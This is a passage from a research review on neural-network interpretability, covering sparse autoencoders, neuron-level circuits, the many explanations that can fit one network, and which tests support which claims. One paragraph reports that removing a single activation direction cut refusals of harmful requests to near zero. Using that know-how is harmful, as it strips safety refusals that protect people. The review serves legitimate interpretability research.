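When a neuron in this model is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Each MLP layer's output is therefore a sum of at most eight such vectors, which is the structure an SAE assumes. The researchers trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. They also used the same settings to train a transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input.

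For each neuron, they found the latent whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder. Both were above the roughly 0.23 expected from the best of 8,192 random directions, but neither method recovered most of the vectors closely. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions of both methods.

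The SAE could have represented the layer's output exactly by learning the neurons' vectors, so neither concepts that lie on curves nor the wrong number of latents explains its failure. The failure is good evidence that a low reconstruction error is not enough to identify the latents a network uses, even when the SAE's assumptions are true. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the transcoder does better because it has to reproduce the layer's whole calculation.

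Their last experiment compressed the sparse layer into a dense one with an eighth as many neurons. The dense layer reproduced the output with a relative squared error of about 8%, and its neurons became polysemantic. The researchers measured how active each dense neuron was, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. Roughly 20 dense neurons accounted for about 80% of the activity linked to a sparse neuron, and a typical dense neuron combined contributions from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and expressions of time after "upon".

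This shows that compression can mix unrelated features, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the dense layer learned only to copy the sparse one, so the experiment does not show how much mixing occurs in ordinary training on text.

### Small circuits in an ordinary model

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that SAEs' apparent advantage over neurons came partly from comparing the wrong variables. Earlier work had used the output of an MLP layer, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, while they used the neurons' own activations. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, there is reason to expect features to line up with neurons, but no such reason to expect them to line up with the output channels.

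They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that need a singular or plural verb, such as "The athlete that the managers" followed by "like" or "likes". They estimated each neuron's effect on the answer, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed the others at their average activations. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the full model's preference for the correct verb remains:

(circuit's preference − baseline) / (full model's preference − baseline)

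The baseline is the preference with all the neurons fixed. For example, if the correct verb leads by 4 logits in the full model, 3.6 in the circuit and 0 at baseline, faithfulness is 0.9.

Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than those made of SAE latents. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect removed the remaining difference. With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the preference.

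The researchers also studied questions that require a model to identify a city's state and then that state's capital, such as Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying the state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons.

Small circuits alone are therefore not a reason to train an SAE or a sparse network. A small circuit may also be hard to interpret, because each of the 200 neurons could still respond to unrelated things in other text. The result is consistent with the smaller circuits reported by Gao and colleagues, who mainly counted edges. An ordinary neuron in Llama reads from all 4,096 channels of the residual stream, so a circuit with few neurons can still have a huge number of connections.

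### Do neurons have one main job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further and argued that most individual neurons are understandable. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates the following for the language model Qwen3-32B, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately:

- Roughly 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
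- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2–4% are not yet understood.

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change since then to better tools and newer models.

The essay also disputes superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons. It proposes that a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, a neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

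In InceptionV1, an older image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. Once the architecture included improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep networks learn, Cammarata found that 99–100% of those neurons were interpretable, with no change in the network's size or training data. An architecture can therefore make neurons interpretable without anyone needing a theory of what they should represent.

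The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata describes the figure as a rough guide from a preliminary audit. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the claim and thinks it stretches the meaning of "readable" too far, IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

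The objection is reasonable, because people can often find a theme in a neuron's strongest activations without being able to predict its other activations. The low scores of the dense models trained on children's stories also seem to conflict with Cammarata's estimate. But those networks were tiny, and an automated description of a neuron's strongest activations may have missed what the neuron does.

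### Predicting neurons from their descriptions

A stricter test is whether a description predicts how a neuron behaves. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues; Goodfire, 2026) applied this test to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts.

AI agents investigated neurons and described them in words. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since knowing a neuron's general topic would often be enough. In a harder test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Removing a neuron damages the network, and using these predictions in place of the real activations undid 73% of the damage that the test could undo.

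Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They conclude that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than the others, although some are genuinely polysemantic. Their results support using neurons as a starting point, but are weaker support for ignoring weak activations, because a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide large effects on rare but important behaviour.

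*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1. So even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a complete explanation of a single prediction would be very long, and longer for larger models.

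The group also notes that the Goodfire figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. If an expert receives only tokens about cooking, even an unselective neuron in it will seem selective for cooking. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the Goodfire model, whose router depends much less on token identity.

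### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most descriptions of neurons start from the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", but an automated description of its activations did not mention the name.

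Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases the researchers sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers.

Facts were spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a fact can be distributed and still be readable. Distribution alone is therefore not a reason to replace neurons with learned latents.

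Findings about recent language models may not hold for other networks, such as older image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the neurons of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, with the principal components of its activations, the directions along which they vary most. Explanations based on neurons captured less of the network's behaviour and were harder for people to understand. Ordinary training therefore does not guarantee a readable set of neurons.

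Ordinary neurons also have practical uses, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Without further training or labelled examples, selected neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled text. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. New sparse architectures should therefore have to beat both the neurons of a good ordinary model and the SAEs fitted to it on tasks like these.

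## Whether imposed structure reveals or manufactures what a model computes

Readable latents can come from a constraint or from ordinary training. In both cases, a different description might fit the same network equally well. There are three main responses to this problem:

- Explanations are not unique, so fitting a structure to a network cannot show that the network works that way.
- Researchers can recover structure, but only relative to stated assumptions and the interventions available to them.
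- It is harmless to manufacture latents as long as the network computes with them.

The evidence best supports the view that recovering what a model computes depends on assumptions and interventions. A network can compute with a latent whose description is false, so showing that the network uses the latent is not enough to confirm the description.

### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested uniqueness in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons. It computes the same function as the network for the four coloured shapes, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways:

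- *Circuit first*: they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations.
- *Algorithm first*: they started from a logical formula for the task and looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps.

The algorithm-first search relies on *interchange interventions*. The researchers copy some activations from a run on one input into a run on another, then check whether the output matches the formula's prediction. In the first toy network, for example, let h₁ stand for "red or round" and h₂ for "red and round". Copying h₂ from the red circle into a run on the red square changes the output from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1. If we count anything below 0.5 as 0, this matches the formula "red or round, but not both", which gives 0 when "red and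 round" is set to true.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas but found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the counts, probably because it left less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

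These counts overstate the disagreement, because some of the explanations are nearly the same. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two match on every hidden neuron and differ only at the output. Other interpretations do conflict. One neuron means "not both" in half of the list and "neither" in the other half, depending on the cut-off between "on" and "off". The latent h₁ is similarly ambiguous because it takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so a cut-off of 0.5 gives "at least one" and a cut-off of 1.5 gives "both". Part of the problem is therefore the requirement that every neuron be a yes-or-no variable, since h₁ could be described as a count without any cut-off.

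Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations can be acceptable if their only purpose is to predict or control a network. Physicists, for instance, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make the same predictions. But anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network uses needs evidence against the alternatives. In these experiments, more than one candidate remained even after choosing for simplicity.

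### Circuits in language models

Exhaustive searches are impossible in language models, but researchers can check whether different analyses give the same circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models' task was to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the tokens were and ran each extraction three times.

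The circuits' connections differed even when the researchers repeated an extraction under the same conditions. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers conclude that the extraction method samples from many interchangeable circuits. As a check, they ran the same tests on small transformers known to use different components for two rules, and the tests detected the difference.

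Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found less agreement about how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit, and converted each circuit into a standard statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread. The statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement was that early layers were responsible, followed by the statement that late layers were. Even between circuits of equal size, the layers differed in 27% of comparisons.

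Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another, so they were not just different samples of one mechanism. The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the extraction method fixed, while Mahale varied both the method and the measure of success. So some of Mahale's circuits may be answers to different questions. At a fixed size, Mahale's circuits were still more consistent than random circuits, so they carry information about the model.

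Several sets of neurons can also have the same effect within one model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the hero made three small language models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28 cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough to cause the switch.

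### Equally accurate networks that differ inside

An explanation can also depend on which network training happened to produce. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer, meaning that copying those units from another run made the output follow that run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

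They found similar differences in language models. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five separately trained models with the same architecture needed two each. When they raised the threshold to 95%, those five models also differed from one another, although only their random seeds were different.

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. One recurrent network went from needing four units to needing three because its best set of three crossed the 90% threshold during training. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its computation may not have changed much either.

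Madsen and colleagues cite this variation as a reason to impose concepts. The models that fit the data almost equally well form the *Rashomon set*, and even an accurate explanation describes only "one arbitrary member" of it. Steerling-8B's design fixes the list of concepts before training, so every run expresses its output in the same terms.

A shared list makes runs easier to compare, but they can still compute different things. Two runs could both have a latent called "Investing and Capital Markets" and leak different information through it. Their agreement on which concepts exist would not be evidence about the data, because the designers chose the list.

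### Recovery relative to assumptions and interventions

Even when many explanations fit a network, others may not. In one of the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, only 4 of 56 candidate formulas matched the neurons, so the test ruled out 52 formulas even though it did not find a unique answer.

Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend stating what a method can and cannot distinguish. They treat the "ground-truth" latents in proofs about contrastive learning as reference variables, which a theorist introduces to specify what a method could recover, and not necessarily as the real causes of the data. The result of such a proof is an *equivalence class*, a set of descriptions that cannot be distinguished using the available observations and interventions.

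The size of this class depends on the tests available. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have identical probabilities a fixed time after the input, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

In the first toy network, an intervention can rule out one description of the final step. Let P be "red or round" and Q be "red and round". The final step could compute "P but not Q" or "exactly one of P and Q". Both descriptions fit all four objects, because no object makes Q true and P false. Setting h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1 creates that combination, and the output is −2, which rules out "exactly one of P and Q". But the two descriptions differ only in this state, which no real object produces.

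Researchers can even test whether an explanation is the smallest possible, as long as they specify the alternatives. To show that two attention heads are enough for a task, He and colleagues needed only one pair that worked. They had to rule out every head to show that no single one was enough, which took about 1,000 interventions per model. Ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) says researchers can reduce the number of surviving explanations by testing more interventions or by restricting the kinds of explanation they will accept. The paper points out that such a restriction is an assumption and not a finding. The constraints in training objectives that impose latents are also assumptions.

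Like contrastive learning in general, a method that learns from pairs of texts cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. This may not matter for some purposes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of latents, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires individual ones.

### One claim at three levels

Joshi and colleagues also use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning to match kinds of claim to kinds of evidence. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests and has a latent r that is usually high when it refuses.

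If r predicts refusal on new prompts, then information about refusal is available at r's layer, but r does not necessarily cause refusal. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent words and separately influence both r and the output.

We can intervene by setting r to a chosen value and measuring how often the model refuses across many prompts. He and colleagues did this with activation-space directions in five language models that refused 65–91% of harmful requests. Removing one direction reduced refusals to 1.4% or less. The direction therefore affects refusal under the tested conditions, but the result doesn't show that it is the only mechanism or that it would work against new ways of bypassing the safeguards.

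A **counterfactual** question is whether a model that complied with one particular harmful request would have refused it if r had been higher. We can't answer this from the average effect of raising r. If raising r increases refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts, it may have switched 20 prompts to refusal, or 40 to refusal and 20 to compliance.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims hard to verify. A network is easier to study than most systems because we can rerun the same prompt with r changed. But the result still depends on what we hold fixed, such as the residual in Steerling-8B, and it applies only to that prompt unless we have a model of how r works on other prompts.

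### A "sports" latent that also encodes gender

A constructed example shows why it can matter whether training manufactured a latent, even when the network computes with that latent and we can predict what happens when we change it.

Suppose a model scores job applications, and its bottleneck has a latent s labelled "sports". The model adds 10 × s points to the score.

| Applicant | Plays a sport? | s | Points attributed to "sports" |
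|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Yes | 1.0 | 10 |
| Woman | Yes | 0.7 | 7 |
| Man | No | 0.3 | 3 |
| Woman | No | 0.0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, s identifies everyone who plays a sport and nobody else. Setting s to 0 for the man who plays a sport lowers his score by exactly 10 points, as predicted, so the network does compute with s. But being a man adds 3 points to the score, and the explanation attributes those points to sport. Someone checking the model for discrimination would find no latent for gender and might wrongly conclude that gender has no effect.

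In terms of the conditions for an inherently interpretable model, s is native and its effects are predictable, but its interpretation is wrong. Comparing applicants who match on sport but differ in gender would reveal the problem. So would replacing s with the true label, which would raise the score of the woman who plays a sport by 3 points.

A defender could rightly blame the label rather than the manufactured latent. If the label described s as a combination of sport and gender, the explanation would be accurate. An explanation of a manufactured latent can therefore be good, but the network's use of a latent is not evidence that its label is correct.

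A common definition of representation would also miss the error. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a two-part definition from Freiesleben: part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the concept is present and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. The latent s meets both conditions for sport. To catch the error, the definition would also have to require that s carries nothing else.

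The second part of the definition can also be hard to test. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 with latents from sparse autoencoders, the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context.

Yavuz found a misleading causal effect in the language model Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27% and had a similar effect on new questions, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The model's answer depended on a roughly constant signal from the selected neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that this signal contained information about particular capitals. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every capital question, so replacing them with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The zeroing results alone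 could make the neurons appear to store knowledge of capitals.

### What each test can show

A null model has to match the claim being tested. Random weights test whether training matters, shuffled labels test whether the concepts matter, and a random rotation of the activations tests whether the individual axes matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 randomised versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. A null model can also expose a weak metric, as sparse autoencoders with frozen parts show.

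To test whether an imposed variable transfers to an unconstrained network, researchers can look for it in one trained on the same task, then check whether changing it there has the predicted effect. The bridges between sparse and dense transformers are an early version of this test. The test's main difficulty is that training a bridge to translate between the networks may create part of the match.

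A fair comparison with a rival theory requires the same data, number of latents and amount of tuning for both. For the simulated pedestrians, a rival theory might replace beliefs and desires with habits and convenience. The control model in that study had no alternative theory built in, so comparing against it could not show whether beliefs and desires were the right variables.

| Test | What passing would show | What passing would not show |
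|---|---|---|
| Null model: the structure disappears or weakens after randomisation | The result depends on what the randomisation removed, such as trained weights or real labels | That the description is accurate or that the network uses the latent |
| Repeated seeds: separate training runs produce matching latents | The data and the training method together favour these latents | That the latents would appear without the constraint, since every run shares it |
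| Intervention: changing the latent has the predicted effect on the output | The output depends on the latent under the tested conditions | That its name is complete or that no other latents could have the same effect |
| Transfer to an unconstrained network: the variable is present there and changing it has the predicted effect | The structure does not depend entirely on the constraint, provided that the translation did not create it | That both networks compute the variable in the same way |
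| Rival theory fitted equally hard: the chosen theory does better | The evidence favours the chosen theory over that rival | That it would beat theories nobody has tried, or that its latents mean what their names suggest |
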